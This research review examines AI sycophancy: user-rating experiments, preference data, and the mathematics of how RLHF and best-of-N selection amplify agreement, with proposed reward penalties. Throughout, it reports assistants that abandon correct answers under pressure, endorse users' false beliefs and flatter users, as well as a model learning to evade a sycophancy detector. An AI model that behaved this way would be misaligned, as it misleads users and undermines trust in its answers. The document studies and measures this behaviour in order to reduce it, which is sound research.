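| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Learning from preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues therefore place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the example answers, and less on the people who rate answers.

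The first row is the most relevant because its mathematics and medical questions have right answers. Two of the three models became less likely to abandon a correct answer. On matters of opinion, where agreeing with the user can't be a factual error, two became more agreeable and none became less so. This is roughly what would happen if preferences favored agreement but also counted against errors. But the changes are only a few points, and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three measures. A company that trains harder on ratings, or uses different ones, could also get different results.

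### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

In all of this preference data, people judged answers without having to act on them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave people a task in which bad advice had consequences. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program.

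Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions. The only difference was an instruction telling one to be sycophantic. Without it, the other tended to correct the misconceptions. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, so that they would bring their own ideas to the chatbot instead of just asking for the solution.

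The researchers scored each repaired program from 0% (no better than the faulty version) to 100% (as good as one with every error fixed). Students improved their programs by an average of 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot but only 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain not distinguishable from zero. Their misconceptions weakened significantly only with the less sycophantic chatbot. When one student asked the sycophantic chatbot about an irrelevant problem, it confirmed the problem and supplied code, and the student spent several turns trying to make the code run.

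The ratings did not reflect this difference. The students' ratings of the chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. They did give the less sycophantic one higher scores for suggesting alternative ideas, for how much the program had improved and for how engaged they had felt. These three differences have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight questions.

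In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 participants said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Seven described a difference related to sycophancy, and five noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting. Some who had noticed a difference blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

The results support neither view. The first view predicts higher ratings for the sycophantic chatbot, but students didn't rate it higher than the other one. They didn't rate the other chatbot higher either, even though it helped them much more and they could check their program's performance as they worked. With 24 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. Bo and colleagues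 describe the ratings as equal, which a sample of this size can't establish.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong

People may rate a wrong answer highly because they think it is right, or they may know that it is wrong and like it anyway. The earlier sum can include both. Let *q* be the chance that a mistaken user believes the agreeing answer is the accurate one. On average, that answer then leads the correction by

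*a* + (2*q* − 1)*b*

If the user is completely convinced (*q* = 1), the wrong but agreeing answer leads by *a* + *b*, the same as for a user who is right. If the user knows the truth (*q* = 0), its lead is *a* − *b*. Suppose users value accuracy twice as much as agreement, with accuracy worth one point and agreement half a point. If 80% of mistaken users believe the agreeing answer, it still leads by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points. If they all know the truth, it trails by half a point.

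Much of the evidence suggests that users favor agreeable wrong answers because they don't notice the errors or the sycophancy. The crowdworkers who chose between falsehoods and corrections did worse as the falsehoods became harder to spot, and most of the students with faulty programs never noticed that one chatbot was merely agreeing with them. In Carro's experiment with factual questions, trust in the sycophantic assistant fell significantly only among people who learned the right answers.

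Some people seem to knowingly accept agreement that is wrong. In Carro's experiment, most participants who used the sycophantic assistant throughout and never learned the answers called it unreliable. The *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't show whether people would prefer approval they knew was undeserved, because participants never learned the forum's verdict on the imagined disputes.

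The two explanations also overlap, because people who want to be right may look less closely at an answer that agrees with them. Users also won't rate a correction as accurate unless they believe it. One of the students was sure that a program was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely), and the less sycophantic chatbot told them directly that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability, because they still thought it was mistaken.

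### Rating the same answers before and after learning the truth

A better experiment would have participants rate matched right and wrong answers before and after learning the truth. Participants would first answer factual questions, including some based on common misconceptions. Each would then read a reply that agreed or disagreed with them. The replies would need to be equally long, detailed and polite so that differences in these qualities didn't affect the ratings.

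Half the participants would rate the reply immediately and estimate how likely it was to be accurate, which gives an estimate of *q*. The other half would rate it after reading a reliable explanation of the right answer and confirming that they accepted it. Separate groups are better than asking the same people twice, since people may repeat their first score to seem consistent. As a check, the first group could still rate the reply again after reading the explanation.

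Applying the earlier sum to ratings from participants who know the truth would give both *a* and *b*. If agreeable but wrong answers still get the highest ratings from people who know they are wrong, the first view is correct about those people. If such answers lead only among people who don't know, users value accuracy more than agreement but often can't tell which answer is accurate. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 between two groups would take about 390 people in each, whereas Carro's groups had 25 each.

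People who learn that an agreeing reply was wrong may also mark it down because they resent having been misled, not just because they want an accurate answer. For personal advice, there is also no explanation that everyone would accept. The researchers could show participants the verdict of a forum or an independent panel, but someone who has just heard that they treated a friend badly may decide that the panel is wrong.

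## How large the effect on ratings is

In one experiment by Naveed and Fain, agreeableness appeared to raise an assistant's rating by most of a point or not at all, depending on which other assistant people rated for comparison.

### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain used written instructions to make four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini:

- The objective version had to put accuracy above agreement, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it.
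- The default version received no added instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic version had to begin by agreeing, raise concerns gently and move towards the user's view if the user pushed back.
- The strongly sycophantic version had to agree even when it had doubts, and never say that the user was wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 200 people in the United States to one version of the assistant. Every participant discussed three proposals with it: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated, on five-point scales, how respectfully the assistant had treated their view, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation.

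The first two rows of the table show how many points higher each version was rated than the objective version. The other rows come from automated tests without participants.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Right answer after pressure (TruthfulQA) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
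| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Sides with both parties to the same dispute | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.25 to 0.3 points on either side of each difference in ratings, so people clearly preferred the other three versions to the objective one. They also trusted the default version 0.52 points more than the objective one. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, and both scored slightly lower on satisfaction.

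Users would appear to reward agreeableness strongly in a test of only the objective and default versions, but not at all in a test of only the default and strongly sycophantic versions.

The objective version also differed in tone. Its instructions were to be respectful but skip unnecessary praise, get to the substance quickly and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary agreement and tone separately, so they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or how the assistant did it.

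Some participants may also have disliked becoming less sure of their opinions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default. This result is less certain than the differences in ratings, because the overall test for falling confidence narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056).

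### Accuracy under pressure

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people and models are prone to answer with common misconceptions. Naveed and Fain had each version of the model answer them, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version only 8.7%. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model abandoned an answer but had hardly affected its general knowledge.

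The most accurate version got the lowest ratings, which Naveed and Fain call the accuracy–approval gap. They add that this does not mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and the policies under discussion had no right answer, so accuracy could do little to raise the ratings.

As a rough calculation, suppose that real conversations went like the TruthfulQA test and that users could recognise a right answer. The objective version would then be right 22 percentage points more often than the default. It would make up its 0.64-point deficit in satisfaction only if a right answer raised satisfaction by 0.64 / 0.22 = 2.9 points, on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. Against the strongly sycophantic version, a right answer would have to add only 0.52 / 0.73 = 0.7 points. Users might care about accuracy enough to reject extreme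 sycophancy, but they are unlikely to care enough to prefer this objective assistant to the default.

Accuracy makes less difference to ratings when users apply milder pressure. In another test, where the user only suggested a wrong answer, the objective version wrongly changed its answer in 3.0% of cases and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 9.7%. Even if a right answer raised satisfaction by four points, the full range of the scale, that 6.7-percentage-point difference would raise average satisfaction by less than 0.3 points.

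The email study tested whether feedback from a less agreeable assistant produced better work. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

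Average grades rose by 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the final grades differed by less than 0.05 points across the four versions, with intervals of up to about 0.2 points either side. The study rules out a large benefit from blunter feedback on simple emails, but a small one remains possible. Most of the writers described their English as advanced, so their emails may have had little room for improvement.

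### From points to a chance of scoring higher

These ratings are easier to compare with those in other studies when converted to *d*, and then to the chance that the more agreeable assistant gets the higher score.

In the live chat in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving assistant scored 0.46 points higher for quality than the critical one, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.66. The standard deviation can be recovered from that interval and the number of participants:

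1. The interval extends 0.195 points either side of the estimate. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.10.
2. With 800 people split evenly, the standard error equals the standard deviation times √(1/400 + 1/400), or 0.071. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.10 / 0.071 = 1.4 points.
3. Dividing 0.46 by 1.4 gives *d* ≈ 0.33.
4. The chance of a higher score is Φ(0.33 / √2), or about 59%.

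Converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives a range of 55% to 63%.

Approval raised participants' rated likelihood of returning by 0.61 points and their quality ratings by 0.46. But the ratings of likelihood also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 2, so *d* is 0.31 and the chance is again 59%. In standardised terms, approval raised the likelihood of returning no more than it raised the quality rating.

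For the imagined disputes, the gains of 0.64 and 0.90 points convert to *d* ≈ 0.37 and 0.51, or a 60% and 64% chance that a random person in the higher-scoring group outscores a random person in the other. This assumes that each estimate compares two groups of about 200 people, because both studies also varied a second factor and so had four groups. Groups of 400 would imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is implausibly wide for a seven-point scale.

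Naveed and Fain don't report standard deviations or group sizes. If each version had 50 users, the default version's lead over the objective one in satisfaction would have a *d* between about 0.6 and 1.0, depending on how similar each person's three ratings were. A randomly chosen user of the default version would then have a 66% to 76% chance of being more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the objective one. This conversion is only approximate, because the default version's average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5, and scores so close to the top of a scale can't follow a bell curve.

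The objective version's deficit is also larger relative to the scale, since 0.64 points is 16% of the distance from 1 to 5, while 0.46 points is 8% of the distance from 1 to 7. This is odd because Cheng and colleagues had told their critical assistant to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, while the objective assistant only had to be accurate and direct. Agreement may affect satisfaction ratings more than quality ratings, but the deficit in trust was also larger, at 13% of the scale compared with 7% for performance trust in the live chat. The objective version's curt style may partly explain the difference, and so may chance, since few people used each version.

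### Why two figures of 59% measure different things

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena (28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8)) and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

The live chat and Chatbot Arena figures are both 59%, but this is a coincidence. The live chat figure compares ratings from two different people, each of whom rated one assistant. A generous person may score the critical assistant higher than a strict person scores the approving one, which pulls the figure towards 50%. If the same people had rated both assistants, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the same average gain would have put the approving assistant ahead about 63% of the time.

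Each Chatbot Arena voter judges both answers, so differences in how generous voters are don't affect the result. But the gap in agreeableness depends on what the two models happened to produce, and may be only one step on the grader's seven-step scale. The live chat tested a much larger gap, between constant approval and constant criticism. A small gap that wins 59% of votes could reflect a stronger preference for agreement than a large gap that wins the same share.

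Nobody randomly assigned agreeableness in Chatbot Arena, either, so accuracy or better writing may account for some of the 59%.

Counting half of the ties (pairs in which both answers are equally agreeable) as wins for agreement lowers the figure to 54% in Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment. Leaving ties out gives a better estimate of how often the more agreeable answer wins when the two differ, while counting them shows how little of the overall voting agreeableness can explain.

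### The studies on one scale

The last column of the table gives the chance that the more agreeable side wins or scores higher, where 50% means no effect.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Size as reported | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | People who agree with or praise someone, against people who don't | Judgements of the person | *d* = 0.23 for agreement, 0.31 for praise | 56%, 59% |
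| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Approving against critical assistant | Quality, 1 to 7 | +0.46 | 59% |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Approving against critical reply | Quality, 1 to 7 | +0.64, +0.90 | 60%, 64% |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic against neutral and challenging assistants | Which one to keep talking to | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one | 69% against neutral |
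| Naveed and Fain | Default against objective version | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | +0.64 | 66% to 76% |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic against default version | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | No significant difference | About 50% |
| Isley and colleagues | More against less receptive criticism, same verdict | Quality, 1 to 7 | +1.50 for human comments, +0.13 for model replies | 78%, 54% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | More against less agreeable answer | Choice between two answers | Margins of +8.6 points (Chatbot Arena) and +1.5 (Community Alignment) | 59%, 52% |
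| Sharma and colleagues | Answer that matches the user's beliefs better, other features equal | Choice between two answers | At most about +6 points | At most 56% |

The 69% for the choice between three assistants excludes people who picked the challenging assistant. Of the rest, 273 chose the sycophantic one and about 125 chose the neutral one. For the rewritten criticism, the same people rated both replies, so the percentages are calculated from the differences between their two ratings, assuming about 500 pairs of ratings for each kind of reply.

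Most estimates for agreement lie between 50% and 70%. The largest figure in the table is for courtesy, but it comes from a comparison with comments from a Reddit forum, which people found much worse. In the experiments on AI, the gains tend to be larger when the less agreeable assistant is unpleasant or blunt.

Gordon's averages for ingratiation between people fall in the same range as the AI results, but they don't show that flattery from a machine works equally well. Higgins, Judge and Ferris found larger effects for ingratiation at work, with correlations of 0.21 in the field and 0.33 in the laboratory, which correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.4 and 0.7.

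### Default models near a ceiling

One explanation for why added sycophancy did not raise ratings is that the default model was already agreeable enough. In tests of feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, Naveed and Fain checked how often the assistant became more positive when the user said "I really like" the work. Excluding ties, the default version did so in 94.7% of cases, slightly more often than either sycophantic version, while the objective version did so in 65.2%.

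The rating scale also limits how large an effect can appear. An average satisfaction of 4.41 can rise by at most 0.59 points, and only if every user gives the top score. People who enjoyed the strongly sycophantic version more than they would have enjoyed the default may have been unable to give it a higher score.

But the default could still have been more sycophantic in some respects. The strongly sycophantic version accepted users' framing much more often, took both sides of the same dispute more than twice as often and abandoned far more right answers. Participants did not rate it any higher. They may not have noticed the extra sycophancy in a short talk about policy, or some may have liked it while others found it insincere. The average ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

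Yu and Rau's results make the second explanation more plausible, since trust in their study fell once validation became excessive. The level of validation accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived warmth but less than 3% of the variation in trust. Validation affected how likeable the assistant seemed more than how reliable it seemed, as ingratiation does between people.

Making GPT-5.4-mini more agreeable did not raise its ratings, but doing the same to a less sycophantic model could. When Yu and Rau had ten models respond to real conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT-5.4 was in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. The models also tended to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work, so the amount that added agreement could raise ratings may vary with the topic.

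Courtesy shows a similar pattern. More receptive wording helped least when the original reply was already receptive. Isley and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Terra highly receptive by default, so it has less room to improve than Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash.

For a developer, the more important effect may therefore be how much ratings would fall if an assistant became less agreeable than it is now. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the drop could be substantial, though it might be smaller for an objective assistant with a friendlier manner.

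### Short conversations, paid participants and strong instructions

The policy discussions lasted 3.4 exchanges on average. Naveed and Fain intended four, but a fault in the interface gave some people fewer. Someone who talks to an assistant every day has far more chances to tire of its praise or come to depend on it. Only the three-week experiment could begin to test whether either happens.

Paying people also changes how they take part. In the policy study, a language model checked each message and rejected those that only said something like "I agree", so participants had to give reasons, which ordinary users don't have to do. Half of the participants used chatbots every day, and 81% had at least sometimes discussed opinions, current affairs or personal matters with one, so the results don't come mainly from newcomers.

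Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Isley and colleagues all recruited people in the United States for their experiments. The margin was smaller in Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries, but its task and mix of questions also differed, so the difference in margins doesn't show that Americans value agreement more.

Giving the assistant strong instructions biases the estimates in both directions. Flattery that is easy to see through may lead to an underestimate of how much subtle agreement raises ratings, while comparison with an assistant told to find fault exaggerates the effect.

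### Clicks with accuracy held fixed

None of these studies measured how agreement changes real users' ratings when accuracy stays the same. Chatbot Arena voters are real users, but the answers they compare can differ in accuracy as well as agreeableness. The regression by Sharma and colleagues held truthfulness constant, but its raters were crowdworkers judging conversations as if they were the user.

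The effect on clicks depends on which users click, so it can't be calculated from *d* alone. Suppose that users' satisfaction follows a bell curve and that agreement raises it by the 0.33 standard deviations found for quality in the live chat. If everyone had to click and half would have chosen thumbs-up anyway, the share of thumbs-up would rise from 50% to 63%. If instead only the most pleased 1% gave a thumbs-up and the least pleased 1% a thumbs-down before the shift, the same shift would raise thumbs-up to 2.3% of users and cut thumbs-down to 0.4%, so the positive share of clicks would rise from 50% to about 85%.

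Real users may give a thumbs-up because their code ran or a thumbs-down because the answer was slow. Agreement would then affect ratings much less than in this example.

A company could measure the effect by randomly showing users one of two equally accurate answers that differ only in how strongly they endorse the user's view. This would be easiest with questions on which the user is right, because the assistant can give the correct answer with or without telling users they are right. If 80% of ratings of the plainer answers were positive, detecting a rise to 82% would take about 6,000 ratings of each version.

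## How training on ratings can turn a small preference into a strong habit

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the harder a developer trains, the more a small difference in score matters. A model can therefore become much more agreeable even if raters choose the more agreeable answer only 59% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often than before.

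### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Reward models usually learn from pairwise preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates raters' choices to the difference between two scores:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference into a probability. Solving for the difference gives the log-odds of the raters' choices:

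r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters choose answer 1 in 59% of comparisons, its reward must be ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36 higher.

Suppose a user has stated a false belief. Some of the model's possible answers endorse the belief, and others correct it. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, the reward gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds over mixed pairs favour agreement.

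Real choices don't fit the formula perfectly, so the proof also allows for error. Suppose every probability, from raters or from the reward model, lies between 10% and 90%. Then average log-odds of 0.36 guarantee a positive reward gap only if the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 3 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap may still be positive, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

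A balanced set of topics would not remove this bias. Raters could favour answers that agree with the user, whether the user is left-wing or right-wing. The reward model would then learn to score agreement highly, even though the data were politically balanced.

### How training reweights answers

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. In the standard version, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for the distance between the new and old distributions of answers. The ideal solution to that problem is

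π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where:

- x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and y is a possible answer
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π_β(y | x) is the probability after training
- r(x, y) is the answer's reward
- β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker
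- Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1

In this idealised form, training multiplies the probability of each existing answer by a weight that grows exponentially with reward, so it adds no new answers. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7 at a pressure of 1 and by about 22,000 at a pressure of 10.

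Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of A is then the model's rate of sycophancy on that prompt, and Shapira and colleagues show that training changes it by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the original model's answers. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when Cov is positive, that is, when answers that agree with the user tend to have larger exponential weights than the rest. Across a set of prompts, sycophancy rises when the average of this expression is positive.

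Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result reduces to a condition on average rewards:

change in sycophancy ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ

Here p is the share of the original model's answers that endorse the false belief, and Δ is the reward gap. Any positive gap, however small, makes the model more sycophantic.

### An illustration of the arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 59%. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief 30% of the time, raters choose the agreeing answer in 59% of mixed pairs, and every agreeing answer has a reward exactly 0.36 higher than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief, which start at 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, by e^(0.36β). At a pressure of β = 1, the odds become 0.61, or a rate of 38%.

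The table shows how often the model endorses the belief after training, for three different shares of raters.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.36 | 38% | 72% | 94% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% | 5% |

With enough pressure, the model almost always does what raters prefer in 59% of comparisons. The last row shows that if raters lean slightly towards corrections instead, the same training nearly eliminates the sycophancy. The pressure therefore isn't harmful in itself.

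The first row probably overstates the problem, because many of the pairs behind the 59% came from users who were right. In the pairs where only one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won between 50% and 58% of the time, depending on the collection. At 50% the reward gap is zero, so no amount of pressure changes the rate.

The pressures of 1, 5 and 10 don't correspond to particular products either. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

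### When agreement grows little or shrinks

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the original model endorses the belief half the time and close to zero when it almost never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected, because it rarely produces answers that agree with the user, and so training has few of them to strengthen.

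Even if a model starts out confident, an answer it rarely gives will stay rare only if the pressure is low or the gap is small. If the model in the example endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, a gap of 0.36 would raise the rate to 1.4% at a pressure of 1, but to 27% at a pressure of 10.

Another exception occurs when raters mildly prefer most agreeing answers but strongly reject a few. Log-odds fall steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a few answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that usually win. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers are harmless and win 73.5% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 20% are alarming and win only 1%. Agreeing answers still win 59% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.8 × 1.02 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.10. The reward gap is therefore negative, and weak training makes the model less sycophantic.

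This protection is also fragile. In the same example, if all corrections have equal rewards, sycophancy falls only at pressures below about 0.04. At a pressure of 1, training has nearly eliminated the alarming answers but made the harmless-looking ones much more common, so the overall rate of sycophancy rises from 30% to 49%. A developer who checked only the average reward gap would have expected sycophancy to fall.

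Strong pressure can also favour the truth. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the best 5% have a reward of 3. Agreement has a much higher average reward, and at a pressure of 1 the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At a pressure of 2 it falls to 13%, because the few excellent corrections become a much larger share of the model's answers. A model that can occasionally write a correction people really like may therefore become more honest with harder training.

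### Measuring the gap in public reward models

To find out how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and tentatively guessing that it does. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

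For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. They scored the answers with public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

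On most prompts, then, the reward models favoured the correction. That fits the finding that people usually prefer corrections but not reliably. The 30–40% could also be somewhat inflated:

- The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers did not control for length or enthusiasm.
- The published list of prompt templates includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts entered the count, some of the positive gaps reflect deserved agreement.
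- A few questions have no right answer. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

These are also small, public reward models. Companies often use much larger private ones, which may be better at recognising errors.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can apply pressure without training the model any further. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The change in sycophancy is then

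N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. This depends only on how answers rank. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one by even a tiny amount, a model that agreed 30% of the time would agree 97% of the time after choosing the best of 10. In practice, answers also differ in reward for many other reasons, which dilutes a small gap.

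Shapira and colleagues split their prompts by whether the reward gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so the test is not fully independent. But it shows that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write can predict how selection changes sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers.

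Earlier best-of-N results were mixed. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose among up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation being scored, the chosen answers were even less sycophantic.

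They also had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth would still have ended up with a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, while the Claude 2 reward model chose one about 75% of the time. Truthful answers were often available, but the reward model scored persuasive false ones higher.

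### How much real training runs change

The theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so actual training could produce much weaker effects. While Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, Sharma and colleagues found that the model became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion and to repeat users' mistakes about poets. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model had reduced the repetition of mistakes, so the outcome depends on the training prompts and the optimisation method as well as the reward model.

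Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a small bias grew during training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, one set of grading criteria emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model using each set of criteria.

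The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups of models grew steadily:

| Training steps | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end of training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the criteria that emphasised the values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The bias grew with training, but by far less than the jump from 30% to 94% in the illustration. Twenty values picked at random produced differences in both directions, so a supportive-sounding goal doesn't necessarily lead to sycophancy.

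In the three open model families that Yang and colleagues studied, preference training raised sycophancy in fewer than half of the comparisons. Yet in all three, the preferred answers in the training data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by a pattern in the models' internal activity linked to agreement. A bias in the data didn't always make the model more sycophantic, perhaps because the training was too weak or because other preferences in the data counteracted it.

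Preference training can also affect models that never went through it. Yang and colleagues note that much of the example text used in training before the preference stage came from leading models, which had already been trained on preferences. Some of the sycophancy present before the preference stage could come from those models.

### A penalty for agreement

If raters' bias is too expensive to remove, a developer can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

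corrected reward = r − λA

For a single prompt, the right penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the illustration, λ comes to exactly 0.36, which cancels the gap and keeps the rate at 30%.

The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but not the relative probabilities within each group, so the model keeps what it learned about good writing and clear explanation. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the original, the penalized model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't make the model any more honest than it was before training. Since calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, the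 researchers suggest a single value that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average.

A is difficult to measure. Someone has to know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty will also discourage agreement with users who are right. A detector then has to recognise endorsement, which is often implicit. An answer can support a belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a mildly approving one.

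Training also makes the detector's mistakes more common, because the model learns to agree in ways the detector misses. If the detector in the illustration misses one agreeing answer in ten, 3% of the original model's answers endorse the belief undetected. With the same penalty of 0.36, the overall rate of agreement is still only 31% at a pressure of 1. At a pressure of 10 it is 66%, and four-fifths of the agreeing answers are of the kind the detector misses.

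Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and selected the best of up to 32 comments.

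Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, and less under the penalised reward. This is encouraging, but choosing among 32 comments gives a model few chances to exploit the probe's errors. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they leave the penalty's other possible drawbacks for later work.

### When the rater also wrote the prompt

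Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief because they find it kinder, even if they don't share the belief. Or they may share the belief and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second explanation matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person certainly holds the belief. They did not test this.

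In the earlier calculation, with agreement worth half a point and accuracy a full point, the agreeing answer led by 1.1 points when 80% of mistaken users believed it. If only 30% of independent raters share the user's belief, the lead falls to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points. It would fall further if independent raters also enjoyed the agreement less. Independent raters would help much less with a misconception that most people hold.

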